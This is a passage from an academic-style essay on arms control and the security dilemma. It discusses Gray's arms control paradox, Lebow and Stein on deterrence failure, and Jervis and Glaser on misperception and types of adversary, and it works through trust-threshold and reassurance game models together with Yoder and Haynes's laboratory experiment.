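The idea that arms control is hardest when most needed is older than Kydd's model. In *House of Cards* (1992), Gray called it the arms control paradox, meaning that the more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in arms control. Sibylle Bauer, who thinks arms control remains useful, summarises the position as the claim that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. Trachtenberg illustrates this with the United States, which neither wants nor needs an arms treaty with Britain or France. It might benefit from one with Russia or China, but he thinks their aims rule it out.

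Suppose that of twenty pairs of hostile states only two ever sign an arms agreement. This would show that such agreements are hard to get, but not what effect they have once signed. Measuring that effect would require comparing the two pairs with similar pairs that did not sign. Supporters of arms control also can't assume that a treaty caused any later improvement in relations, because rivals who sign may already be on better terms than those who don't, and their relations might have kept improving without a treaty.

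Gray's argument therefore needs a further premise, that any agreement enemies do sign cannot matter much, because neither would give up anything important. Dodge reports that Gray considered arms control either impossible or unimportant. Gray had some evidence for this premise. He argued in 1982 that the strategic arms talks of the previous decade had only recorded the existing balance of forces. But the premise is hard to reconcile with his account of the ABM Treaty. If the treaty ended a competition that the United States was winning, then two enemies signed an important agreement. Enemies can sign an agreement without wanting the same thing from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the Nixon administration as pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage together when it negotiated the treaty.

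Dodge's argument has a similar problem. She says that adversaries arm with little regard for what the United States does, but also that they use treaties to stop the American programmes that trouble them most. If those programmes trouble them enough to negotiate, the United States has something to trade. The paradox is more convincing as a claim about détente. A treaty can change what enemies build without ending their hostility, and the ABM Treaty does not show otherwise.

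Amy Nelson uses "arms control paradox" to describe a different obstacle, in which uncertainty about new technology and other conditions makes agreements both more necessary and harder to reach. Governments can reduce uncertainty by exchanging information, which Bauer counts as part of arms control, but they cannot remove a hostile aim that way. Trachtenberg supports continuing discussions with Russia and China, but thinks they would probably expose more disagreements instead of narrowing them.

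### Whether treaties lull democracies

Some critics fear that arms treaties lead democracies to neglect their defences, an effect known as lulling. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones examined it in the 1980s. In one scenario Dodge describes, a government that has presented a treaty as a success does not want to tell voters that the other side is breaking it and that they are less safe. It plays down the violations and delays a response, and people who raise the alarm get a reputation as enemies of peace. She thinks authoritarian governments ignore treaties that become inconvenient, so treaties restrain democracies more. Trachtenberg thinks that even the hope of an agreement can delay new weapons.

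The incentive is real, but it is hard to say how much it matters. The United States neglected its nuclear forces in the 1990s, just after its main enemy had collapsed, and it would probably have spent less on them with or without treaties. Dodge herself attributes the large Western reductions of those years to a belief that trade would make countries such as Russia and China more liberal. A treaty can also have the opposite effect, if a government promises its generals new weapons in return for their support. Lulling does harm only if the rival is actually dangerous. When both states are security seekers, a decline in public worry about the other side is part of détente.

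### Challengers who act from need

In the deterrence model, a challenger acts because it sees an opportunity. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein studied ten cases in which deterrence had failed and concluded instead that leaders were most likely to resort to force when they felt acutely vulnerable, because of strategic weakness abroad or political trouble at home. Lebow had earlier studied crises in which the challenger expected its opponent to back down, and found that the challenger usually had little reason to expect this. In most of them, the defender had stated its commitment clearly and often, and had given every sign that it could and would fight for it.

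One of Lebow and Stein's main examples is the War of Attrition, which Egypt began against Israel in 1969. Egypt could not accept having lost the Sinai peninsula two years earlier, but it was too weak to retake it. Its leaders chose a limited war and persuaded themselves that Israel would take heavy casualties without escalating. Israel responded by bombing deep inside Egypt. Lebow and Stein argue that Israel had shown no lack of strength or resolve, and that Egypt's leaders had thought mainly about their own predicament and hardly at all about what the Sinai meant to Israel. Further threats against leaders in this position may make an attack more likely by adding to the pressure on them to act.

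Lebow and Stein accept that some challengers seize opportunities, and they cite Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 as an example, although Iraq also feared that Iran would export its revolution. Supporters of deterrence usually reply that where it failed, the defending state had carried it out badly, for instance by making a threat that was not credible. This argument is hard to settle because historians disagree about how credible past threats were.

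The choice of cases is a more serious problem. When deterrence works, often nothing happens, which leaves little to study. Lebow and Stein chose failures partly for that reason, and they concede that the same pressures may have been present where deterrence held. Their ten cases show that desperate leaders sometimes ignore firm warnings, but they don't show how many other leaders such warnings stopped.

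Their finding also supports the spiral model less than one might expect. Egypt's leaders wanted the Sinai back and feared a growing crisis at home. If Israel had cut its air force, Egypt would still have lacked the Sinai, and an attack would have looked easier.

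## How the view of the adversary decides what restraint can do

### What the two camps disagreed about

Restraint may calm a frightened adversary and tempt a greedy one, so people who disagree about the adversary will usually disagree about restraint. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, thought that "differing perceptions of Soviet intentions" explained most of the Cold War argument over firmness and conciliation, which some observers traced instead to moral values or methods of analysis. Writers such as the psychologist Charles Osgood and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni described the Cold War as a spiral of misperception, while their opponents defended deterrence. The spiral theorists assumed that the Soviet Union was a status quo power that behaved aggressively because it was afraid, and Jervis complained that they offered little or no evidence for this.

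His claim is plausible because each camp can accept most of the other's reasoning. Spiral theorists can agree that concessions to Hitler were a disaster, and defenders of deterrence can agree that threatening a frightened neighbour is foolish. They disagree about which mistake is more likely with the adversary they face.

### The trust threshold

A simple game makes the claim exact. In the version by Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, two states decide at the same moment whether to arm or hold back. A greedy state always arms. If A is a security seeker, its payoffs are:

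| A's choice | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −l |
| Arm | g | 0 |

Here l is greater than 0 and g is less than 1, so A wants to do whatever B does. Let t be A's trust, the probability it gives to B being a security seeker, and suppose that B would hold back if it were one. Holding back is then worth t − (1 − t)l to A, and arming is worth tg. Holding back is at least as good when

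t − (1 − t)l ≥ tg, or equivalently t ≥ l / (l + 1 − g).

The two quantities in the formula are A's losses from its two possible mistakes. A loses l if it holds back against a greedy state, and it gives up 1 − g if it arms against a security seeker that held back. The threshold is the loss from misplaced trust divided by the sum of the two losses.

Suppose g is 0.5 and l is 1, which makes the threshold 0.67. One adviser in A's government puts trust at 0.8. At that level, holding back is worth 0.6 and arming 0.4, so she recommends restraint. A second adviser puts trust at 0.3. At that level, holding back is worth −0.4 and arming 0.15, so he recommends a build-up. The advisers have the same values and use the same rule, so they disagree only because their estimates of B differ.

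However, this holds only if the threshold lies between their two estimates. If each state could defend itself easily, l might be 0.25 and g 0. The threshold would fall to 0.2, and both advisers would recommend restraint. If a military lead were decisive, l might be 2 and g 0.9. The threshold would be 0.95, and both would recommend arming. People who agree about the adversary can therefore still disagree about whether to arm if they disagree about the weapons.

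They can also disagree about what will impress the adversary. Jervis later described a dispute among British leaders in the 1930s over how to deter Hitler. Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordination of defence, argued that a stable economy was itself a deterrent, which was a reason to limit military spending. Churchill wanted a much larger army. Jervis comments that neither side tried as hard as it could have to learn how Hitler saw the world. Settling the dispute required knowing how Hitler judged British strength, which is separate from knowing what he wanted.

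The derivation also assumed that B would hold back if it were a security seeker, but B will do so only if it trusts A. If A is certain that B is a security seeker but knows that B's trust in A is only 0.3, A should expect B to arm and should therefore arm too. Even when both states are above the threshold, each will arm if it expects the other to. An arms agreement can help in this situation without changing either side's trust, because it gives each a reason to expect the other to hold back.

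A needs less trust if it moves first and B can see what it does. A then gains nothing by arming, because B will arm in reply, so g drops out of the calculation and the threshold becomes l/(1 + l), or 0.5 in the example. But B may mistake A's restraint for a build-up. If the probability of this is π, the threshold is l / [(1 + l)(1 − π)]. It rises to 0.56 when π is 0.1 and returns to 0.67 when π is 0.25, which cancels the advantage of moving first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that such mistakes are more likely where actions are hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations. Even a threshold of 0.5 is too high to persuade the doubtful adviser, whose trust is well below that.

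### Why evidence may not settle the disagreement

The advisers might come to agree by watching what B does. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a security seeker in B's position would arm with probability 0.8, because it is afraid, and a greedy state with probability 0.95. The game above assumed that greedy states always arm, but a real one might occasionally hold back to save money or to deceive.

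If B builds up, the doubtful adviser can reason as follows. Out of 100 chances, he gives 30 to B being a security seeker, and in 24 of those it would have armed. He gives 70 to B being greedy, and in 66.5 of those it would have armed. His trust should therefore be 24 out of 90.5, or 0.27. The same calculation gives the other results:

| | Trusting adviser | Doubtful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Before B acts | 0.80 | 0.30 |
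| After B builds up | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| After B holds back | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| After B holds back, if weakness forced it to | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The advisers learn little from a build-up, because either kind of state would probably have armed. They learn much more from restraint, since a security seeker is four times as likely as a greedy state to hold back. Restraint more than doubles the doubtful adviser's trust, but his trust stays below his threshold of 0.67, so he still recommends arming. Neither adviser changes policy whatever B does this time, though repeated restraint might persuade the doubtful one.

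The last row is the most discouraging for a government that hopes its restraint will be noticed. If the doubtful adviser thinks B held back because it had run out of money, he will assume a greedy state would have done the same, so his trust stays at 0.30. His view can be reasonable, since poverty does sometimes make states cut their arms. The advisers now disagree about both why B acted and what it wants, and B's conduct alone may not settle either question.

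Jervis compared this problem with looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball close by makes the same pattern on the retina as a basketball further away, and without other clues the observer cannot tell which one it is. He thought such cases were relatively rare in vision but common in international politics. He therefore objected when Osgood treated Westerners' distrust of whatever the Soviets praised as a psychological quirk. Someone who believes that the Russians are aggressive has a logical reason to suspect their moves.

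He made the same point about Churchill and Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Churchill was right about Hitler, but like Chamberlain, he fitted ambiguous events into the theory he already held. He did not consider whether the appeasers could better explain each Nazi action. If so, knowing which side of such a dispute is more open-minded does not tell us which side is correct.

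A state's view of its adversary can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. If A arms because it distrusts B, B will arm in response even if it is a security seeker, so A's mistaken distrust persists or, as in the spiral model, grows. Misplaced trust is easier to discover, because a state that holds back against a greedy rival soon sees the rival arm. But discovering the mistake this way may do the state serious harm, which is why a government might prefer mistaken distrust, even though it lasts longer.

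Ambiguous events can have a similar effect. Jervis warned that many events provide less independent support for an image than decision makers think, because the image has already shaped how they interpret the events. Suppose five border incidents occur, each just as likely with a security seeker as with a greedy state. They should not change anyone's trust. But if the doubtful adviser expects hostility and treats each incident as equivalent to a build-up, his trust falls from 0.30 to about 0.15, and he feels better informed even though the incidents gave him no evidence about the adversary's motives.

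Advisers' starting estimates may have little to do with the adversary. Jervis cites an experiment in which business executives from different departments analysed the same hypothetical company. The researchers asked them to consider the good of the whole firm, but their answers heavily reflected their own departments. He also cites a historian's account of Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London before the Second World War, who had run financial and shipping agencies and found it easiest to explain German aggressiveness by Germany's economic troubles. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to past conflict as another common source of mistrust. A long history of war with the adversary is some evidence about its aims, but that evidence may be out of date if the adversary has changed its government.

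### How real leaders have judged intentions

The adviser who attributes restraint to weakness resembles John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, assumed that decision makers act on their image of a situation rather than on "objective" reality. He used content analysis, which classifies and counts statements, to trace Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union. When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker or less successful, while his general opinion of it hardly changed. Given this image, even real Soviet concessions would have done little to improve relations.

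This evidence is limited because Dulles was one man, and a secretary of state speaks in public partly to persuade allies and voters. He may also have been right that weakness was behind some of the Soviet concessions. His image of the Soviet Union was not completely fixed, either. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Eisenhower and Dulles did alter their perceptions of the country, but not until 1956, after three years of great change following Stalin's death.

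In a 2013 article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary's long-term intentions. The first was that they look for actions that require sacrifice from the adversary, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organisation. The second was that they look at military capabilities, so a unilateral cut in arms would reassure them. The third, her own "selective attention" thesis, was that leaders notice what fits their expectations and theories or makes a vivid impression, while intelligence agencies rely on what they specialise in collecting, usually data on weapons.

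She examined British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials. The results strongly supported selective attention and gave the other two explanations mixed support.

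Yarhi-Milo's account of the doubtful adviser is more pessimistic than the calculation above. The calculation used Bayes' rule, under which people who start with the same beliefs respond to the same evidence in the same way, and evidence against a belief always weakens it at least a little. Yarhi-Milo argues that some decision makers do not revise their beliefs at all, even when the adversary must make sacrifices to produce the evidence. She expects hawks to dismiss a reassuring action as a trick or as the result of economic or domestic pressures. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether someone considered such an explanation and found it convincing, or would have accepted any explanation.

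The missile numbers in an arms control agreement are the kind of abstract evidence that, in Yarhi-Milo's account, leaders are reluctant to rely on. They give more weight to meetings with their counterparts and, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo, often ignore their own experts' evaluations. A missile cut might therefore convince the intelligence analysts but not the president. The negotiations could matter more to the president than the limits, since they bring the leaders together. Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the leaders or the analysts judged intentions correctly, so her findings don't show that personal impressions are misleading. Her cases also cover only how two democracies judged dictatorships, and leaders in Moscow or Berlin may have used different evidence.

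### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Jervis's main advice to people in such a dispute was to decide in advance what evidence would count against their view. The doubtful adviser would have to say beforehand whether he thought B was poor enough for a lack of money to explain a freeze on its weapons. If he said it was not, and B then froze them, he would have to raise his trust to 0.63 and could not attribute the freeze to poverty. The trusting adviser needs to do the same, because if she would attribute every build-up to fear, none could show her that B is greedy.

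Testing an adversary's intentions is hard to do well. Jervis noted that people need to know a lot before they can state precise expectations, and that decision makers must constantly consider whether the other state is deceiving them. A greedy state that learned what the test was would try to pass it, so the best tests use costly signals.

He also advised people to be suspicious when beliefs with no logical connection all support the same policy. Americans who favoured a ban on nuclear tests tended to believe that fallout was very harmful, that further tests would improve weapons only slightly, and that a ban would make peace more likely. Opponents of the ban tended to disagree on all three. In Finland in 1939, people who thought it would be disastrous to give the Soviet Union a military base also believed that Moscow would back down if Finland refused. Those who thought Finland could safely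 make concessions believed that Moscow would fight.

These examples fit poorly with Jervis's own claim about the Cold War dispute. The harm from fallout does not depend on Soviet intentions, so if the two camps had differed only about those intentions, they should have agreed about fallout. People may have formed their view of the adversary first, and it then influenced their other beliefs. Or they may have preferred a policy for some other reason and adopted whatever beliefs supported it, including beliefs about the adversary. In the second case, better evidence about Soviet aims would have changed fewer minds than Jervis's claim implies.

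Jervis also suggested having some officials argue for unpopular interpretations. He thought that only someone trying to show that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to have noticed that certain ships bound for Cuba had unusually large hatches and were riding high in the water. This indicated a light but bulky cargo, such as missiles. An official with the opposite task might look for signs of restraint that everyone else had explained away.

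Jervis also thought that people can more easily hold on to their beliefs when contradictory information arrives bit by bit, because they can explain away each piece separately. A large amount at once is more likely to make them reconsider. He later advised rivals to exchange small concessions because large ones are risky, but by his own reasoning the other side will find small concessions easier to dismiss.

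Finally, Jervis told decision makers to consider how the adversary would respond if they were wrong about it. In the game, this means considering l. Suppose that inspection would let A detect a build-up by B early and catch up quickly, so that l falls from 1 to 0.2. With g still at 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.29, so the doubtful adviser, whose trust is 0.3, can now recommend restraint. The advisers can then agree on a policy while still disagreeing about B.

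### Glaser's four types of adversary

So far the adversary has been either a security seeker or greedy. Glaser argued in his 1992 article that this leaves out important cases, because how safe a state feels is a separate matter from whether it is greedy. The two features give four types:

| The adversary | What a build-up does | What restraint does |
|---|---|---|
| Secure security seeker | Serves little purpose, and may make it insecure | Keeps it secure, but there is little hostility to reduce |
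| Insecure security seeker | Frightens it further, so that it arms in turn | Makes it feel safer, so that it has less reason to arm |
| Secure greedy state | Makes expansion harder | May encourage it to demand more |
| Insecure greedy state | Makes expansion harder, but adds to its fear | Reduces its fear, but may encourage it to demand more |

The spiral model describes the insecure security seeker, and the deterrence model describes the secure greedy state. Glaser thought their most important omission was the state that is both insecure and greedy. Iraq may have been such a state when it invaded Iran in 1980. The spiral model does not fit this kind of state, because it would want to expand even if it felt safe. The deterrence model does not fit either, because it assumes the adversary knows it has nothing to fear from the defender.

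The usual prescriptions are also incomplete for a state that is both greedy and insecure. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) describes them as deterrence for a country facing a greedy state and dealing with the security dilemma for one facing an insecure state. A country facing a state of the mixed type has to do both at once. The most promising way is to build forces that can defend but are of little use for attack. Glaser pointed out in 1992 that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy, even if a state adopts it without an agreement. For example, A might fortify its border instead of buying bombers, which would make A harder to invade but give B no new reason to fear an invasion.

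When the same weapons serve for both attack and defence, a state cannot arm without threatening its adversary. A verified limit can then make both sides safer by assuring each that the other is not about to start a build-up. But Glaser notes that agreements are harder to reach when attackers have the advantage, because each side has more to lose if the other cheats.

A government that is unsure whether its rival is frightened or greedy may end up with the same policy as one that is sure the rival is both, because each needs to be able to defend itself without adding to the rival's fear. The dispute between the two advisers therefore matters less than it first seemed, at least when defensive forces are available and affordable. Glaser did not think reassurance was always right, even with a frightened rival. Competition may bring military benefits that outweigh the political damage, and in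 extreme cases the rival's fears may be so severe that war is unavoidable and the government should prepare for it.

Glaser's types also make historical evidence harder to interpret. Some historians argue that Germany wanted to expand and deliberately provoked war in 1914. Glaser replied that this would not by itself discredit the spiral model, because Germany might have wanted war out of insecurity. To reject the model for 1914, one would have to show that Germany's interest in war did not come from fear.

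Greed and insecurity are also matters of degree, as Glaser acknowledged. Yarhi-Milo's study has a middle category of "opportunistic" states, which would like to gain power but don't actively seek it when the likely losses appear high. With such a rival, restraint does no harm as long as the remaining forces are still enough to deter expansion. The game of trust leaves out both opportunistic and insecure greedy states, because it assumes that a greedy state arms whatever happens. It therefore exaggerates the risk of restraint with a rival whose arming depends partly on cost or fear.

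### Factions inside the rival

The trust threshold rests on a more basic assumption, that B has a single set of aims, which A is trying to discover. But B may contain moderates who would be satisfied with the status quo and hard-liners who would not. Glaser argued that A's military policy can help one of these groups against the other. If B's hard-liners have predicted that A will exploit any weakness, and A instead shows restraint, the moderates have a stronger case and may gain power, which would change B's policy without anyone in either group changing their mind.

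Such an effect can make restraint worthwhile even when trust is below the threshold. Suppose that B's moderates have a 65 per cent chance of controlling policy if A holds back, but only a 40 per cent chance if A arms. Both figures are below the threshold of 0.67. But with l at 1 and g at 0.5, holding back is worth 0.65 − 0.35, or 0.30, while arming is worth at most 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.20, even if the moderates would hold back in either case. A's restraint is valuable here because it makes the moderates more likely to govern B, which evidence about B's present intentions could not do.

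This gives arms control another possible route to détente. Glaser cites the political scientist Jack Snyder, who suggested that negotiations on conventional forces could give civilians a larger role in Soviet defence policy, which the military had dominated. Glaser also cites Matthew Evangelista, who argued that contacts between Soviet civilian reformers and Western Europeans who favoured non-offensive defence had influenced Gorbachev's policy on conventional forces. The talks and contacts matter because they strengthen or inform particular people, whatever limits the two sides eventually sign. The mechanism can work in the United States too. Glaser thought the Reagan and Bush administrations had probably learned to prefer cooperation, but even if they had not, shifts in American public opinion would have weakened their case for intense competition.

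A's build-ups have the opposite effect, since they seem to prove B's hard-liners right. B's moderates can reply that A is only reacting to B's own earlier build-up, and that A will stop if B does. Glaser thought they probably could not sustain this argument unless A reciprocated soon after B changed course. If A waits years to be sure the change is real, the moderates may have lost power by then, and A will conclude that it was right to wait.

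But hard-liners can explain restraint too, by telling B's public that A held back because B was strong and that B should now press its advantage. Whether people believe them depends partly on how well B's institutions assess foreign policy. Glaser observed that a whole country can assess it badly, because armed forces and other groups benefit from an exaggerated threat. This can happen in democracies too. He cited a report that American supporters of missiles with multiple warheads exaggerated Soviet progress on similar weapons to strengthen their case.

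Outsiders may also misjudge the factions or fail to see them. In a 1976 book that Domsalla quotes, Jervis wrote that people commonly see another state's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. Even in retrospect, historians have disagreed about one such case, that of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In works that Glaser cites, Evangelista asks whether the Eisenhower administration defeated Khrushchev's disarmament initiatives, while William Taubman argues that American policy was correct, given how belligerent Khrushchev's own policies were.

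Glaser was unsure what the United States should do if hard-liners regained power in Moscow after the Cold War. The deterrence model implies that it should compete. But he thought competition would probably backfire if Russia's institutions were bad at evaluating foreign policy, since they might not recognise that Russia's conduct had provoked the American response.

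## When restraint can change the other side's mind

The doubtful adviser could explain away B's restraint because a greedy state might have shown it too. Restraint becomes a costly signal only when a greedy state would have had to give up too much to imitate it. But a sacrifice large enough to deter a greedy state may also be more than a frightened security seeker dares to make.

### Osgood's plan of small steps

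In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), Osgood proposed that a state should take small conciliatory steps on its own, invite its rival to reciprocate, and take larger steps if the rival did. Scholars usually call this approach GRIT, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Osgood with developing it. People most often cite President Kennedy's initiatives of 1963 as an example. The plan is attractive because it can start without a treaty, so the rival doesn't already have to trust the first state enough to sign one.

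The first steps have to be small because a frightened state will not risk much. But a greedy state can also take a small step without giving up much, and it has a motive to do so if it expects larger concessions in return. Whether the plan can build trust therefore depends on the size of the steps.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) lists several actions that might serve as signals: cutting military spending, passing up an easy chance to expand, investing in mainly defensive technology, or joining an institution that limits what the state can do. All of these reduce a state's ability to conquer others, which matters more to a state that wants to conquer them. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd argued more generally that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks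 for the sake of mutual cooperation. He applied this argument to Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West.

### Kydd's reassurance game

Kydd's game has two rounds. In each round, two states decide at the same moment whether to arm or hold back, and between the rounds each sees what the other did. Yoder and Haynes give the states these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a security seeker | Payoff to a greedy state |
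|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It arms and its rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back and its rival arms | −1 | −1 |

The two types lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but only the greedy state would rather exploit a rival than cooperate with it. The table gives the payoffs for the second round. The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake. If α is 0.5, the first round might concern a limit on one kind of missile, and the second might concern a treaty that covers twice as much.

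With these payoffs, a security seeker in a one-round game would hold back only if its trust, t, were at least 0.5. Suppose trust is lower than this on both sides. The first round can still help if security seekers hold back in it and greedy states arm, because each state then learns whether the other is a security seeker or greedy. In the second round, two security seekers both hold back, and a security seeker that has met a greedy state arms.

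The values of α that produce this result follow from the payoffs. The algebra here is not taken from Yoder and Haynes. A security seeker that holds back in the first round expects α[2t − (1 − t)] from that round and 2t from the next. If it arms, it expects αt from the first round and nothing from the second, because its rival now takes it for a greedy state. Holding back is at least as good when

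α(3t − 1) + 2t ≥ αt, or equivalently α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

A greedy state that arms in the first round expects 2αt and then nothing. If it imitates a security seeker, it expects α[t − (1 − t)] at first and then 2t, because it can exploit any security seeker it has deceived. It will arm straight away when

2αt ≥ α(2t − 1) + 2t, or equivalently α ≥ 2t.

The first step is therefore a reliable signal when α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t):

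| Trust | Smallest stakes that stop a greedy state imitating | Largest stakes a security seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

The last row agrees with Yoder and Haynes's predictions for trust of one in three. They tested six values of α and expected 0.8 and 1 to separate the two types, greedy states to imitate sometimes at 0.6 and below, and everyone to arm at 2, which lies exactly on the boundary.

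Suppose trust is 0.2 and α is 0.5. A security seeker expects 0.2 in total from holding back first and 0.1 from arming, so it holds back. A greedy state expects 0.1 from imitating and 0.2 from arming, so it arms. If α falls to 0.3, the greedy state does better by imitating, and its rival learns little from seeing it hold back. If α rises to 1, the security seeker arms too.

A state may hold back in the first round even when it thinks its rival is probably greedy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain this as an option value. A state that holds back can cooperate later if the rival turns out to be a security seeker and arm in the second round if not, whereas arming first gives up the chance of cooperation with either kind of rival.

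The upper limit is above the lower one at any level of trust greater than zero. This is why Kydd concluded in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), in a passage Yoder and Haynes quote, that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. At trust of 0.1, the first step must be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of what comes later. No government can value a missile limit that precisely, and it would also need to know the level of trust. A step worth half as much as the later treaty works well when trust is 0.2, but no security seeker would take it when trust is 0.1.

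High trust creates the opposite problem. When trust is two in three, α has to be at least 1.33, so the first step must be larger than the second. If α is lower, a greedy state shows restraint in the first round to exploit its rival in the second. Rivals who already trust each other fairly well should therefore not infer much from a record of small successes.

Even when α is in the right range, the game has another equilibrium in which everybody arms in both rounds. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in ignoring it, because states that trust each other enough are unlikely to settle on arming when cooperation would leave them better off. This reasoning is less convincing for old enemies, who may expect each other to arm simply because they always have.

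### Too cheap to believe or too dangerous to send

The narrow range resembles an objection that the political scientists Evan Braden Montgomery and Sebastian Rosato had already made, in articles of 2006 and 2015. As Yoder and Haynes summarise it, a frightened or distrustful state cannot risk sending a convincing signal, because restraint would leave it open to attack. If attack is difficult or unlikely, restraint is safe, but then greedy states will show it too while they wait for a better opportunity. On this view, restraint is rarely if ever both safe enough to show and risky enough to be convincing.

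Both belong to a debate over offensive realism, the theory that great powers can never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. If this were true of all rational states, restraint could never change a rival's mind.

The objection treats the stakes as fixed. In Kydd's game, two frightened states can choose a smaller first step, and there is always some size that a security seeker will risk and a greedy state will not. A rational rival that sees such a step has to revise its opinion. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory about rational states, although they think it may still describe how some people behave. They also report that in later models, several of them their own, reassurance is possible in theory even while power is shifting from one state to the other.

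This reply refutes the claim that no credible signal can exist. It is a weaker answer to the claim that governments will seldom find one, because the range of suitable first steps is narrowest where reassurance matters most. Real disputes also don't offer first steps of every size. If the only limit that inspectors can verify is large, two very distrustful states may have no suitable first step. The game also assumes that a state's type stays the same in both rounds. Even a signal that perfectly reveals a state's current aims is of limited use to a rival that worries about the next government.

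### The laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested the game with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University. They ran 18 sessions, each with 24 to 43 repetitions of the game, and collected 8,046 observations. In each repetition, the experimenters paired players at random and gave each one the dollar payoffs of either a security seeker or a greedy state. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other was a security seeker, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The value of α varied at random between 0.2 and 2. After the first round, players guessed the other's type and said how confident they were, and they earned 50 cents if the guess was right.

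The results went in the direction Kydd's model predicts. As the stakes rose, restraint fell faster among greedy players than among security seekers. Security seekers made up less than 60 per cent of the players who held back in the first round when α was 0.2, and nearly 85 per cent when α was 2. Players noticed the difference, and their trust rose more after a rival held back at high stakes than at low stakes. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

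But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had chosen favourable conditions. In 14 of their 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two security seekers should always have ended up cooperating. Across all levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate for any value of α was just over 40 per cent. With high trust, it reached 54 per cent when α was 1. With low trust, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

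In conditions where a rational security seeker should have held back in the first round, players armed 43 per cent of the time. This cost them money. With high trust and α at 0.6, holding back first earned 91 cents on average and arming earned 65. Fear of risk may explain part of this, but the players who armed also judged their rivals less accurately. When they saw a rival hold back, their trust rose by 0.19 and they identified the rival's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 and 79 per cent for players who had held back themselves. The experimenters had told everyone the odds, so different starting estimates cannot easily account for the gap. These players seem to have differed in how they responded to evidence, whereas the two advisers in the earlier example disagreed because they began with different levels of trust.

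One person's pessimism also reduces what everyone else can gain from restraint. Suppose that trust is one in three, only 60 per cent of security seekers hold back in the first round, and players treat anyone who arms as greedy. The chance that a rival will cooperate is then 0.2, and the useful range of α drops from 0.67–2 to 0.40–0.67. This rough calculation fits Yoder and Haynes's preliminary trials with low trust, where reassurance worked best at lower stakes than they expected from the model.

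Yoder and Haynes treat the poor results under low trust as evidence against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust does not matter. They add that the model itself has a narrower range when trust is low, so the results do not refute its logic. Reassurance was harder in the experiment than in real diplomacy because chance set the stakes, whereas governments can look for a suitable first step, and because players could not talk to each other. It was easier in that players were told the odds that their rival was greedy, which governments never are, and no player's country was at risk. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may reason better than undergraduates, but officials also have more to fear from a mistake.

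### Jervis's two variables

The payoffs in the game depend on military conditions as well as on what the states want. Jervis argued in 1978 that two such conditions largely determine how severe the security dilemma is: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether other states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Jervis divided this into two questions. The first is how much a state has to spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it needs only 50 cents and A adds $100 worth of forces, B can respond with $50, A with another $25, and so on, until the race ends with A having added about $133 and B about $67. If it needs $1.20, B responds with $120 and A with $144, and the race has no natural end.

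The other question is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces that exist. This is the problem of crisis stability. Before 1914, governments remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected the next war to favor the attacker too. They recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and, once war seemed likely, hurried to move first. But once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if governments had known this beforehand, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

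When defence has the advantage, a state loses less by trusting an adversary that turns out to be hostile. The American dispute over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb was partly about how large that loss would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

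In the reassurance game, the useful size of a first step depends heavily on the loss from holding back while the rival arms. If trust stays at 0.2 and this loss falls from 1 to 0.5, the same algebra as before moves the useful range of α from between 0.40 and 0.67 to between 0.67 and 2. If the loss is 2, the range shrinks to between 0.22 and 0.29. Strong defences reduce the loss, so they allow a frightened state to take a much larger first step. They also require a larger step, because a greedy state can imitate restraint more safely too. A step worth half as much as the later treaty is convincing when the loss is 1, but too small to be convincing when the loss is 0.5.

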